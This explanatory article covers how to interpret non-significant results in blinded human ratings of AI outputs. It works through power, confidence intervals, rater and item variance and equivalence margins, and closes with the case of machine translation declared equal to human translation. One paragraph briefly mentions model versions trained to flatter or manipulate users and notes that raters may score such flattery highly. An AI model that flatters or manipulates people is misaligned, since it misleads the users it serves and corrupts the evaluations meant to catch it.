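# Interpreting null results in blinded human evaluations of AI outputs: power, margins and equivalence

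## What a blinded rating study measures and what a non-significant result means

A blinded rating is a judgement of an output by someone who does not know which system or person produced it. Researchers collect such ratings to compare AI systems on qualities that automatic scores capture poorly, such as the soundness of advice or the naturalness of a translation. Many of these comparisons end in a null result, which means that the statistical test did not reach significance, usually defined as a p-value below 0.05. A null result alone does not show that the two systems performed equally well or that people could not tell them apart, though researchers often report it that way. How much it can support depends on the number of ratings, how widely they vary, and the question the raters answered.

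### How such a study works

In a blinded rating study, two systems respond to the same set of prompts (one of the "systems" may be a human expert). Raters see the responses in random order, without the systems' names. They either score each response, often from 1 to 5, or choose the better of the two, sometimes with the option of a tie.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models that turn requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker settings. Twelve people listened to audio clips and asked for any change they liked, and the researchers kept 30 of the requests. Eleven of the twelve returned to rate, on a 5-point scale, how well each model had met each request, without knowing which model they were hearing. Across the 660 ratings, the smaller, specially trained model averaged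 3.04 and GPT-4o mini averaged 2.92, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

*TextSeal* (2026) used the choice format to evaluate its watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks a text as machine-written. Evaluators chose between watermarked and ordinary outputs, with ties allowed. The net win rate was 0.38%, and a test that excluded ties gave p = 0.54.

Both systems answer the same prompts because some prompts are hard for any system, and subtracting one system's score from the other's on each prompt removes most of that shared difficulty. The study's main result is the average of these paired differences. It is an average over particular prompts and raters, and it concerns only the quality named on the rating form, so a form that asks about helpfulness does not measure accuracy.

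Blinding keeps raters' opinions about AI, or about a particular company, out of the scores. Researchers can measure the influence of those opinions by attaching labels at random. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated written advice labelled "human" or "AI" regardless of its real source. Advice with the human label averaged 3.91 and advice with the AI label 3.60. But the texts written by a language model scored higher than those written by humans, 4.05 against 3.46. If the two effects simply add, an open comparison with truthful labels would have hidden about half of the model's lead.

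Not every study finds this bias. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories with a human label, an AI label or no author line, and found no reliable effect of the label on ratings of creativity, enjoyment, recommendation or originality. This is also a null result, though the observed effects were uniformly small. Blinding is an easy precaution whether or not labels bias ratings, even if raters can still guess the source from the style.

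### A worked example and the basic terms

Suppose a company wants to replace an old system with a new one. It has blinded raters score both systems' responses to 100 prompts on a 5-point scale, then subtracts the old system's score from the new system's score on each prompt. The 100 paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, so a gap of a full point in either direction is not unusual on a single prompt. The average difference is −0.10, which means the new system did slightly worse in this sample.

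Another 100 prompts would have produced a somewhat different average. The standard error measures how much the average would vary from one such sample to the next. For paired differences it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts:

SE = 1.0 / √100 = 0.10

The null hypothesis is that the true average difference, over all prompts of this kind, is zero. The observed average lies exactly one standard error from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.32. If the true difference were zero, about 32% of such studies would still show an average difference of 0.10 or more in either direction. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that the calculation also relies on every other assumption of the analysis, including that nobody chose which analysis to publish after seeing the results. They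 also warn against reading a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.32 does not mean that the systems have a 32% chance of being equal, because the calculation already assumes that they are.

Zero is only one value that an analyst can test. The same arithmetic works for any other supposed true difference:

| Supposed true difference | Distance from the observed −0.10 | p-value |
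|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | 2 standard errors | about 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 standard error | 0.32 |
| −0.10 | none | 1.00 |
| −0.20 | 1 standard error | 0.32 |
| −0.30 | 2 standard errors | about 0.05 |

The 95% confidence interval contains all the values that such a test would not reject at the 5% level. Here it is −0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or roughly −0.30 to +0.10. Over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

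In a significance test, a Type I error is a significant result when the true difference is zero, and a Type II error is a non-significant result when a true difference exists. Power is the probability of a significant result when the true difference is a stated size, so a study with 80% power for a given difference would miss it one time in five.

### What the reader may conclude

The company's analyst could truthfully report "no significant difference (p = 0.32)", but the table shows that a true difference of −0.20 fits the data exactly as well as a true difference of zero, and −0.10 fits better than either. The interval is more useful because it shows that the data fit poorly with a loss of more than 0.30 points or a gain of more than 0.10, but are compatible with anything in between. An average loss of 0.30 would result if the new system scored a full point lower on three prompts in every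 ten and matched the old one on the rest. If a loss of that size would matter to the company, it still does not know whether the new system is that much worse.

Medical statisticians have made this point for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding (bleeding from swollen veins). The trial enrolled 100 patients, although its reported sample-size calculation called for 1,800. It therefore had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments truly differed by the amount the investigators considered worthwhile. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

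*Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), a letter by the same two statisticians, discusses a trial in which removing the adenoids was judged ineffective against further ear infections. The confidence interval included an absolute risk reduction of 18%, which would spare nearly one patient in five. The trial was designed to detect a reduction of 25%, so the disagreement is partly about how large a benefit has to be to matter.

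Several non-significant results are not necessarily stronger evidence of no effect than one, because pooling them can reveal an effect. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five were significant. Together, the 24 trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies with p = 0.10 each, which are all non-significant, but a standard formula for pooling their p-values gives p = 0.01.

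Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give two possible causes of a non-significant result. Either there is no meaningful difference, or there is one but the study's observations were too few or too variable to detect it reliably. The p-value does not distinguish between these causes.

The warnings have not changed practice much. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals. They estimated that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect. Their broad definition included soft wording such as "the groups were similar", and when an article contained several relevant statements, the coders picked the most revealing one, which was very often mistaken. But an estimated 54%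 to 62% of articles still explicitly denied an effect in the wider population, and only 4% to 8% discussed the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. These percentages may not carry over from psychology to AI evaluation, but the habit is clearly common among people with statistical training.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 licensed clinicians to rate answers to readers' letters in a Swedish newspaper, some written by the newspaper's experts and some by GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. On scientific quality, GPT-4 averaged 3.46 and the experts 3.21 (p = 0.10), and the abstract calls the ratings "comparable". The study expressed the difference as an odds ratio, here the odds of a higher rating for an AI answer relative to an expert one, where 1 means no difference. The estimate was 1.53, with a 95%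 interval from 0.92 to 2.53, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage for GPT-4 to a large advantage. The team had planned for 64 raters but ran short of money and time, and they acknowledge that the study lacked sensitivity to smaller effects.

Stylianou and colleagues handled their p-value of 0.095 more carefully. They state that a non-significant result does not prove two models equivalent, and they report a 95% interval for the difference of −0.02 to +0.25 points, where positive values favour the smaller model. They then ran a separate test for equivalence, as *TextSeal* did.

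Confidence intervals also seem to help readers interpret non-significant results. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people interpret statistics. Among Australian students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, against 13% when they saw a confidence interval. But people also misread intervals. In a Dutch survey of students and researchers, only about 2% recognised that all six statements about an interval were false.

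### Three claims that a null result is used to support

"No significant difference" often stands in for one of three stronger claims, and each needs different evidence.

One claim is that the two systems are equally good. No study can show that a difference is exactly zero, so this has to mean that the true difference is too small to matter in either direction. In the worked example, the claim is justified only if a loss of 0.30 and a gain of 0.10 are both too small to matter.

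A weaker claim is that the new system is not worse than the old one. This claim depends only on the lower end of the interval, so the company must decide whether it could accept a loss of 0.30. A large gain would not count against the claim. Both claims need a margin, which is the largest difference that would still be unimportant, and the company must set it before seeing the data.

The remaining claim, that people cannot tell the systems apart, is about perception, and average quality ratings do not test it. Readers might easily distinguish a terse system from a chatty one and still give both the same average score. They can also respond to a difference between two sets of poems without recognising which set a machine wrote. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems on 7-point scales and then judged whether a human or an AI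 had written each one. The readers rated the AI poems higher than the human ones, yet the original research, by Porter and Machery, found that people judged AI poems to be human-written more often than they did poems by famous poets.

"Cannot tell apart" may mean that people cannot name the source or that they notice no difference at all, so it needs its own definition. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses the second, stricter meaning for images that an attacker has altered to fool a computer vision model. People rated how modified each picture looked, and an alteration counted as imperceptible if the average ratings of altered and original pictures differed by no more than a stated tolerance, 0.2 points in this analysis. In the study by Franke Föyen and colleagues, by contrast, the finding that clinicians could not distinguish AI from expert advice rests on a non-significant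 result (45% correct guesses, p = 0.27).

The choice of claim matters especially when a study compares aligned and unaligned versions of the same model. Here, "aligned" means that developers have trained or prompted the model to serve the user well, and "unaligned" means that they have trained or prompted it to do otherwise, for example to flatter or manipulate. (Stylianou and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that a model's settings match listeners' tastes.) Because the researchers have tried to make the two versions behave differently, similar ratings are weak evidence that they are equally good. Raters who enjoy flattery may score it as highly as honest advice, and a blinded rating records their judgement of the response, whether or not the response served them well.

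## Statistical power: how small a difference the study could have found

The company in the worked example compared two systems on 100 prompts and could not tell whether the new one was worse. It could have anticipated this, because an analyst with a rough idea of how much the ratings will vary can calculate in advance how large a true difference must be for a study to be likely to find it. The calculation is short when every judgement comes from a different person and concerns a different prompt. When the same few people rate everything, the calculation has to account for that, and it often shows that the difference would need to be much larger.

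### The smallest detectable difference

A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result when the observed average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In the company's study the standard error is 0.10, so the cut-offs are −0.196 and +0.196. If the study were repeated many times, the observed averages would be roughly normally distributed around the true difference, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. If the true difference were exactly at a cut-off, half of the observed averages would be too close to zero to be significant, so power would be 50%.

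For 80% power, the usual target, the true difference has to lie further out. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off:

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE

For the company this is 0.28 points. The same reasoning gives the power for any other true difference, in either direction:

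| True difference | In standard errors | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 52% |
| 0.28 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 98% |

If the new system really were worse by 0.10, the study would have missed it about five times in six.

To plan a study, the analyst turns the formula round. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of prompts, the number needed is:

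n = (2.8 × SD / difference)²

With a standard deviation of 1.0, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 785 prompts. Halving the difference quadruples the number of prompts, so detecting 0.05 would take about 3,140. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the same formula and applies it to 100 people and a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, where the power is about 52%, as in the table.

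Readers can also calculate the smallest detectable difference from a published confidence interval. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the smallest detectable difference is about 0.71 times its width. Stylianou and colleagues report an interval of −0.02 to +0.25 for the difference between their two audio models, which implies a smallest detectable difference of about 0.19 points, compared with an observed difference of 0.12. For the 43 clinicians in the study by Franke Föyen and colleagues, the same calculation (on a logarithmic scale, because the result is an odds ratio) gives an odds ratio of about 2.1, meaning the odds of a higher rating would have had to roughly double for the study to detect the change reliably.

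### Why ratings are not independent

Dividing by the square root of the number of ratings is correct only if each rating is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the company now recruits 10 raters, and each scores both systems on the same 50 prompts. The resulting 500 paired differences are not all separate evidence. A rater who likes long answers may favour the new system on all 50 prompts, and if the old system makes a bad mistake on one prompt, all 10 raters will mark it down.

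Each paired difference is then the sum of four parts:

- the true average difference between the systems
- the rater's lean, meaning how much more (or less) than average this person favours the new system
- the prompt's lean, meaning how much more (or less) than average this prompt favours the new system
- a residual, which covers everything else, including a person's particular reaction to one pair of responses

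When the analyst averages all 500 differences, a rater's lean enters 50 times. It does not cancel out across prompts, because it is the same on every one of them. It can cancel out only against the leans of the other nine raters. In the same way, a prompt's lean can cancel out only against the leans of other prompts. For R raters who all rate I items (the general word for prompts, texts or whatever else people rate), this gives:

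variance of the mean difference = (rater variance)/R + (item variance)/I + (residual variance)/(R × I)

The standard error is the square root of the total.

The rater and item variances in this formula measure how much the difference between systems varies from rater to rater and item to item. A rater who marks everything down adds nothing to them, because the harshness lowers both systems' scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three raters blindly scored each model's code and output. The variance between raters was 0.0014, against 2.80 for the error term, and the study concludes that the raters were highly consistent. But the variance between raters measures differences in harshness, and a rater who consistently favored one model would have added to the error term instead.

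Suppose the standard deviations are 0.3 for raters, 0.6 for prompts and 1.0 for the residual:

| Term | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.3² / 10 | 0.0090 |
| Prompts | 0.6² / 50 | 0.0072 |
| Residual | 1.0² / 500 | 0.0020 |
| Total | | 0.0182 |

The standard error is √0.0182 = 0.135, so the smallest detectable difference is 0.38 points. Raters contribute the most to the standard error, although they vary least, because there are only 10 of them.

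The study's 500 differences carry about as much information as 80 independent ones. An analyst who treated all 500 as independent would add the three variances (0.09 + 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.45), divide by 500, get a standard error of 0.054, and wrongly conclude that the study could detect a difference of 0.15.

An underestimated standard error is best known for producing false positives. With a standard error of 0.054, the analyst declares significance whenever the observed average is more than 0.106 from zero. But the average's true standard deviation is 0.135, so two equally good systems would produce a "significant" difference in about 43% of studies instead of 5%.

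The same mistake can produce a false finding of equivalence. Suppose the company has decided that differences of up to 0.20 in either direction are unimportant, and it observes −0.05. The analyst who assumes independence reports a 95% interval of −0.16 to +0.06, which lies inside the margin, and concludes that the systems are equivalent. The correct interval is −0.31 to +0.21. It is 0.53 points wide, so it could not have fitted between −0.20 and +0.20 whatever the raters had answered. If the new system were truly worse by exactly 0.20, the mistaken interval would still fall inside the margin in about 20% of studies, when a valid one would do so in at most 2.5%. (Sample sizes for equivalence need a calculation of their own, which comes with the tests.)

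Averaging the 10 raters' scores on each prompt and analysing the 50 averages gives a standard error of 0.096. This method accounts for the shared prompts but leaves out the rater term. The standard error is therefore valid if the conclusion concerns only those 10 people, for example because they are the company's own review panel, but too small for a claim about users in general.

The effect also appears in real data. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares significance tests that track each rater's behaviour across items with tests that ignore it. Tracking it gave higher p-values and raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

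### Why more raters cannot make up for few prompts

Adding raters shrinks the rater and residual terms but not the item term. With 50 prompts, the item term is 0.0072, so the standard error cannot fall below 0.085 and the smallest detectable difference cannot fall below 0.24. Even with unlimited raters, a true difference of 0.20 would reach significance in only about 65% of studies, and the rest would produce null results.

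The limit exists because the 50 prompts are a sample. With enough raters, the study could establish almost exactly how the systems compare on those 50, but the company wants to know how they compare on the prompts its users will send. The number of raters also sets a limit. With 10 raters, the smallest detectable difference cannot fall below 0.27, no matter how many prompts the study uses.

The next table uses the same three standard deviations for several designs:

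| Design | Paired judgements | Standard error | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 raters, all on the same 50 prompts | 500 | 0.135 | 0.38 |
| 100 raters, all on the same 50 prompts | 5,000 | 0.091 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 raters, all on the same 50 prompts | 50,000 | 0.086 | 0.24 |
| 10 raters, all on the same 500 prompts | 5,000 | 0.100 | 0.28 |
| 50 raters, each on 10 prompts of their own | 500 | 0.067 | 0.19 |
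| 500 raters, each on one prompt of their own | 500 | 0.054 | 0.15 |

A study in which 50 raters each judge 10 different prompts, for 500 judgements in total, can detect a smaller difference than a study with 50,000 judgements of the same 50 prompts. The calculation that assumes independent judgements is correct when every judgement has a new rater and a new prompt, so its figure of 0.054 reappears in the last row.

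Spreading the work this widely has drawbacks. Recruiting and instructing 50 people takes longer than recruiting 10, and may be impossible if the raters have to be doctors. When only one person judges each pair of responses, the analyst also cannot measure how much raters agree. But prompts are usually easy to add in AI evaluation, since the systems can answer as many as the researchers write. So a study that needs several opinions on each response can split its raters into groups and give each group its own prompts.

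Whether to add raters or prompts first depends on which term is larger. Under the same assumptions, a study with three raters and 100 prompts could detect a difference of 0.54. Increasing the raters to 10 would lower this to 0.33, while increasing the prompts to 1,000 would lower it only to 0.49. The choice also depends on the measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of how well two models match human judgements, a somewhat different task from rating their outputs. Extra ratings per item helped more when the measure was the average size of the errors, and extra items helped more when it was the number of items on which each model won. Even with 1,000 items, comparisons using average error needed at least 25 raters to reach significance.

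### What power studies found between 2020 and 2022

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) provided the first broad evidence on power in this field in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They collected 117 comparisons between a new model and its best competitor from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing. All used rating scales, which they converted to run from 0 to 1. In 69% of the experiments people rated 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. Experiments most commonly used three ratings per item, but about a third did not report the number.

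Card and colleagues used simulation to find out what such designs could detect. Simulation also works for designs too complicated for a formula. The researcher assumes a true difference and realistic amounts of variation, generates an artificial dataset, and runs the planned test on it. After thousands of repetitions, the share of datasets with a significant result in the right direction is the power. Papers rarely published how much their raters varied, so the team estimated this from several large datasets with many ratings per item.

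With the variation found in most of those datasets, a study with 3 raters and 100 items had less than 80% power to detect a true difference smaller than 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. On a 5-point scale that is 0.8 points, almost the distance between "good" and "very good". Under more favourable assumptions, detecting a difference of 0.05 (0.2 points on a 5-point scale) still required at least 10 ratings for each of 100 items. These figures are rough because the datasets were a convenience sample. The team recommended larger samples, particularly more raters per item than the three typical in the field.

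Card and colleagues also warn that when a small study reaches significance, it tends to exaggerate the difference. In the company's original study, if the true difference is −0.10, the result can be significant in the right direction only when the observed average is below −0.196, almost twice the true difference. A researcher who plans a follow-up around that published figure will collect too few ratings and will probably get a null result.

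Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, argued that the usual analysis wastes some of a study's power. Averaging the scores on a scale from "very disfluent" to "very fluent" treats neighbouring points as equally far apart, whereas an ordinal model assumes only that they are in order. The ordinal model represents each rater's underlying impression of quality on a continuous scale and estimates the thresholds between one answer and the next.

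The two researchers simulated studies with 3 or 10 raters per item and 50, 100 or 500 items. Each simulated rater saw only 25 items, which is more realistic than having everyone rate everything. Both the ordinal and the conventional model allowed the difference between systems to vary across raters and items. The ordinal model detected true differences more often in every setting, and with 50 items it had about as much power as the conventional model had with 100. The simulations may overstate the ordinal model's advantage on real ratings, because the simulated ratings came from an ordinal model. Each setting also had only 100 simulated studies, so an individual power estimate could easily be off by several percentage points.

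Howcroft and Rieser's work also includes a repeat of an earlier rating study, in which raters received more detailed instructions and agreed more than in the original. This suggests that better instructions can increase power without more ratings, because less disagreement means less variance and so a smaller detectable difference.

Translation research shows what larger evaluations can detect. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons that Microsoft had run between translation systems over two years, each with about 1,200 judgements (600 per system) on a scale from 0 to 100. For each language pair, they looked for the observed difference above which at least 95% of the comparisons were significant.

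In the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, this threshold ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 points. The typical difference between systems was smaller in nine of the ten. For English to French, for example, the threshold was 3.8 points and the median difference 1.2. Most of the budget had therefore gone into comparisons that ended without a winner. (In 2018, researchers had treated a non-significant result of this kind as a tie between machine and human translation.)

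Wei and colleagues then simulated how many judgements an English-to-French comparison would need:

| True difference, in points out of 100 | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 404 |
| 2.0 | 856 |
| 1.0 | 3,434 |
| 0.5 | 12,498 |

This growth roughly follows the square rule given earlier, so detecting half the difference takes about four times as many judgements, although they describe it as exponential. They regard the figures as lower bounds. Using automatic quality scores to remove some of the variation usually saved less than a quarter of the judgements, but the comparisons needed at least twice as many.

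Stopping early helped more, saving 18% of the judgements at the existing level of power. The evaluators test the results at planned points during data collection, using a stricter threshold to account for the repeated testing. They stop if the difference is already significant, or if the p-value is above 0.5 and significance looks unlikely. A null result from a comparison stopped for the second reason is based on fewer judgements and has a wider confidence interval than one from a comparison that ran to the end, so it is even weaker evidence about whether the two systems are equally good.

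### Sample sizes in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits suggest that practice has changed little. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers in which people evaluated longer generated texts, all from the main language-processing conferences of 2024 and 2025. None used a power analysis to choose its sample size, and only 9% reported statistical measures such as significance tests or confidence intervals. The coders gave credit for any information on a point, however thin.

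Among the papers that reported these numbers, the median was 170 rated samples and three raters. The number of samples ranged from 10 to 23,040. Fifteen percent of papers did not report the number of samples, and 23% did not report the number of raters. The median number of samples looks higher than in the 2019 papers, but the two surveys are not directly comparable, because Mei and colleagues also counted yes-or-no judgements and choices between two texts. Three is still the most common number of raters.

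The variance formula gives an idea of what the median study could detect. Suppose three raters all score both systems on 170 prompts, with the standard deviations used above. The standard error is 0.185, and the smallest detectable difference is 0.52 points on a 5-point scale. Differences between raters account for 88% of the variance. The 0.52 figure is too low, because three people give only a very rough estimate of how much raters vary, and a proper test has to allow for that. The figure would be 0.18 if the researchers limited their claim to the three people they hired, but researchers seldom want to draw conclusions about only those people.

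Papers often report too little for a reader to attempt this calculation. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set, the model agreed with the final human coding about as often as two human coders agreed with each other. The papers gave the total number of items for 86% of the tasks, but reported whether the raters had been trained for only 19%. Papers that used people to evaluate models consistently reported less than papers that used people to build datasets. Reporting improved until about 2021 and has improved more slowly since, although a major group of conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022.

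A few studies do report their statistical power. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a paper on simplifying legal texts, gives a power of 0.33 for a comparison between two automatic measures, in answer to a question on a standard evaluation form. Few papers report power this low, perhaps because few forms include that question.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports an advance calculation that the study needed 796 observations per condition to detect a change from 50% to 57% in how often a behaviour occurs. Although this was not a blinded human study, it had the same problem of repeated observations. The paper states that its advance calculations assumed independence and were only approximate guides. A reader should therefore take 796 as a minimum and judge the result by the interval from the final analysis, which allowed for the repetition.

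### Why power calculated from the result adds nothing

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate observed power, which is the power their study would have if the true difference equaled the one they observed. They reason that high power makes a null result convincing, because the study would have found a difference if there had been one.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 scientific journals that recommended some form of power calculation after the experiment. Two of the journals had a policy of asking authors for one. Hoenig and Heisey showed that observed power can't help interpret a null result, because it only restates the p-value. In the company's original study, the p-value of 0.32 corresponds to an observed difference of one standard error, for which the table of power at the start of this section gives 17%. Any other study with a p-value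 of 0.32 from the same kind of test also has an observed power of 17%, whether it had 20 raters or 20,000. A p-value of 0.10 always gives 38% and a p-value of 0.05 gives 50%, so a null result in an ordinary test of this kind never has high observed power.

Comparing null results by their observed power can rank them in the wrong order as evidence of no difference. Suppose two studies of 100 prompts each observe a difference of −0.10. In one, the standard deviation is 0.6, which gives p = 0.10 and an observed power of 38%. In the other, it is 1.0, which gives p = 0.32 and an observed power of 17%. The less variable study's data fit a difference of zero less well, yet its higher observed power would make it count as the better evidence of no difference. Its confidence interval is −0.22 to +0.02, compared with −0.30 to +0.10 for the other study, so it is more precise and points more clearly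 towards a small loss.

Some papers still calculate power from the difference they observed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares labels written by people with labels from an automated process, and reports a power above 0.99 "for the observed contrast". The simulation behind this figure does allow for repeated judgements of the same items. But power that high means only that the observed difference was more than four standard errors from zero, which the p-value and the interval already show. The paper also estimates that about 20 fully rated items would have been enough, which could help someone plan a similar study if the true difference is as large as the observed one.

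A study's failure to detect a difference does not establish that the true difference is smaller than the smallest detectable one, although Wei and colleagues suggest a cautious version of that inference for translation systems. The company's study could detect a difference of 0.28 and detected none, but its confidence interval extends to −0.296, so the data are compatible with a loss larger than 0.28.

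Hoenig and Heisey give a more extreme case, with an observed mean of 2 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The result is not significant, and the study had 97% power to detect a true mean of 4, yet the interval includes 4. The argument from power fails because it is based only on the result not being significant. It leaves out where the estimate fell, which here was just short of the cut-off.

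Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that power calculations made after a study are not automatically invalid, and that researchers trust calculations made in advance too readily by comparison. This argument is partly fair. The power to detect a difference of 0.20, chosen because it would matter to users, describes a design equally well before and after the data arrive. It can show that a study was too small to be worth repeating in the same form. Calculating power for the observed difference does not have this use, and neither calculation can replace the interval as a summary of the data.

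A useful report of a null result gives the estimated difference and its confidence interval, with a standard error that accounts for variation across both raters and items. It also gives the number of raters, the number of items, who rated what, the difference the study was designed to detect and the variation assumed in planning it. Hoenig and Heisey recommend an equivalence test for researchers who want to claim that the systems are equally good. Card and colleagues also ask for the anonymised ratings, which let other researchers check the standard error and plan the next study with realistic figures for how much raters and items vary.

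## How machine translation was declared equal to human translation, and why the claim failed

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) used a null result to claim that a Microsoft system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Microsoft released all the ratings, and within two years other researchers had shown that the system was worse than the human translation it had supposedly matched.

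### The definition and the evidence for it

Hassan and colleagues first defined human parity intuitively, saying that a machine reaches it if a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent in quality to a human one. They then adopted a statistical definition, which requires "no statistically significant difference" between the scores people give to machine and human translations. A study can meet the statistical definition just by failing to find a difference, without providing the evidence of equal quality that the intuitive definition requires.

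The test sentences came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual competition. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English translation, and rated how accurately it conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100. The nine sets of translations they rated included the output of the team's best system, Combo-6, a new human translation that Microsoft had ordered from a vendor, and a "post-edited" translation, or machine output that people have corrected.

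Combo-6 averaged 69.0 and the new human translation 68.5, with more than 1,800 ratings each. The difference was not significant, so the team declared parity. They limited the claim to this test set and acknowledged that the system still made mistakes.

They also repeated the evaluation on three other samples of sentences. The human translation scored higher than Combo-6 every time, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points, but none of these differences was significant, so each result counted as parity under the statistical definition.

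### What the definition rewards

A smaller study reaches parity more easily. Suppose the company's new system from the worked example is truly worse by 0.20 points, and the paired differences again have a standard deviation of 1.0:

| Prompts | Standard error | Chance of declaring parity |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2% |

Careless rating also makes a system more likely to be declared at parity. If it doubled the standard deviation, a system tested on 100 prompts would be declared at parity as often as one tested on 25 is in the table. But with 40,000 prompts, a system with a true shortfall of 0.02 points, which no user would notice, would be denied parity 98% of the time.

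Microsoft's team ran its main evaluation three times on the same sentences, with about 600 ratings per system each time. In the second and third rounds, the post-edited translation scored 1.2 and 1.6 points below Combo-6. Neither difference was significant, so the two counted as being at parity. When the team pooled all three rounds, giving about 1,800 ratings per system, the gap was similar, at 1.7 points, but it was now significant, and the post-edited translation no longer had parity with Combo-6.

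Speech researchers have used the same criterion. *NaturalSpeech* (2022) claims "human-level quality" for a text-to-speech system on a popular dataset because listeners' comparisons showed no statistically significant difference from human recordings. The paper adds that this does not mean the system can surpass or replace human speakers, but it still calls the system's speech "statistically indistinguishable" from the recordings, a result any system could achieve with few enough listeners.

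### Whole documents

Microsoft's raters judged sentences in isolation and in random order. This favored Combo-6, which also translated one sentence at a time, over human translators, who read the whole article. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether the lack of context had hidden a difference.

They recruited professional translators, who compared Combo-6 with Microsoft's human translation and chose the better one, with ties allowed. Four of them saw the Chinese source and judged accuracy, and another four saw only the English and judged fluency. All of them judged both single sentences and whole articles. Leaving out ties, the results were:

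| Question | Text shown | Choices for the human translation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) | 0.24 |
| Accuracy | Documents | 104 of 178 (58%) | below 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) | below 0.01 |
| Fluency | Documents | 99 of 143 (69%) | below 0.001 |

When these professionals judged the accuracy of single sentences, they produced the same null result as Microsoft's crowd workers. Low power does not explain this well, because the 95% confidence interval for the human translation's share runs from about 38% to 53%, which excludes the 58% found with whole documents. More judgements of single sentences would probably not have revealed the difference, because some of the errors were visible only across several sentences. In one article, for example, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while Combo-6 gave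 it three different names, including "Twitter Move Car".

The accuracy result for documents is less secure than it appears in the table. Its p-value is about 0.03, and the test treated all 178 choices as independent even though more than one translator judged each document. A test that accounted for these repeated judgments might not have found a significant difference. The fluency results are much stronger.

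### Original language and professional raters

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, identified another problem in the test set. Only half of its 2,001 Chinese sentences were originally written in Chinese. WMT's translators had produced the rest from English articles, so Combo-6 was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the original Chinese half's vocabulary was 13% more varied on a standard measure. The researchers expected the translated half to favour the machine.

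Five people ranked the human translation, Microsoft's and one from Google Translate, reading the sentences in order with adjacent sentences visible. For text originally written in Chinese, the human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's. For text originally written in English, Microsoft's scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings and found the same pattern.

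Simple averages of those ratings, which Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) published in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, show how the tie came about:

| Original language of the text | Human translation | Combo-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both together | 68.5 | 69.0 |

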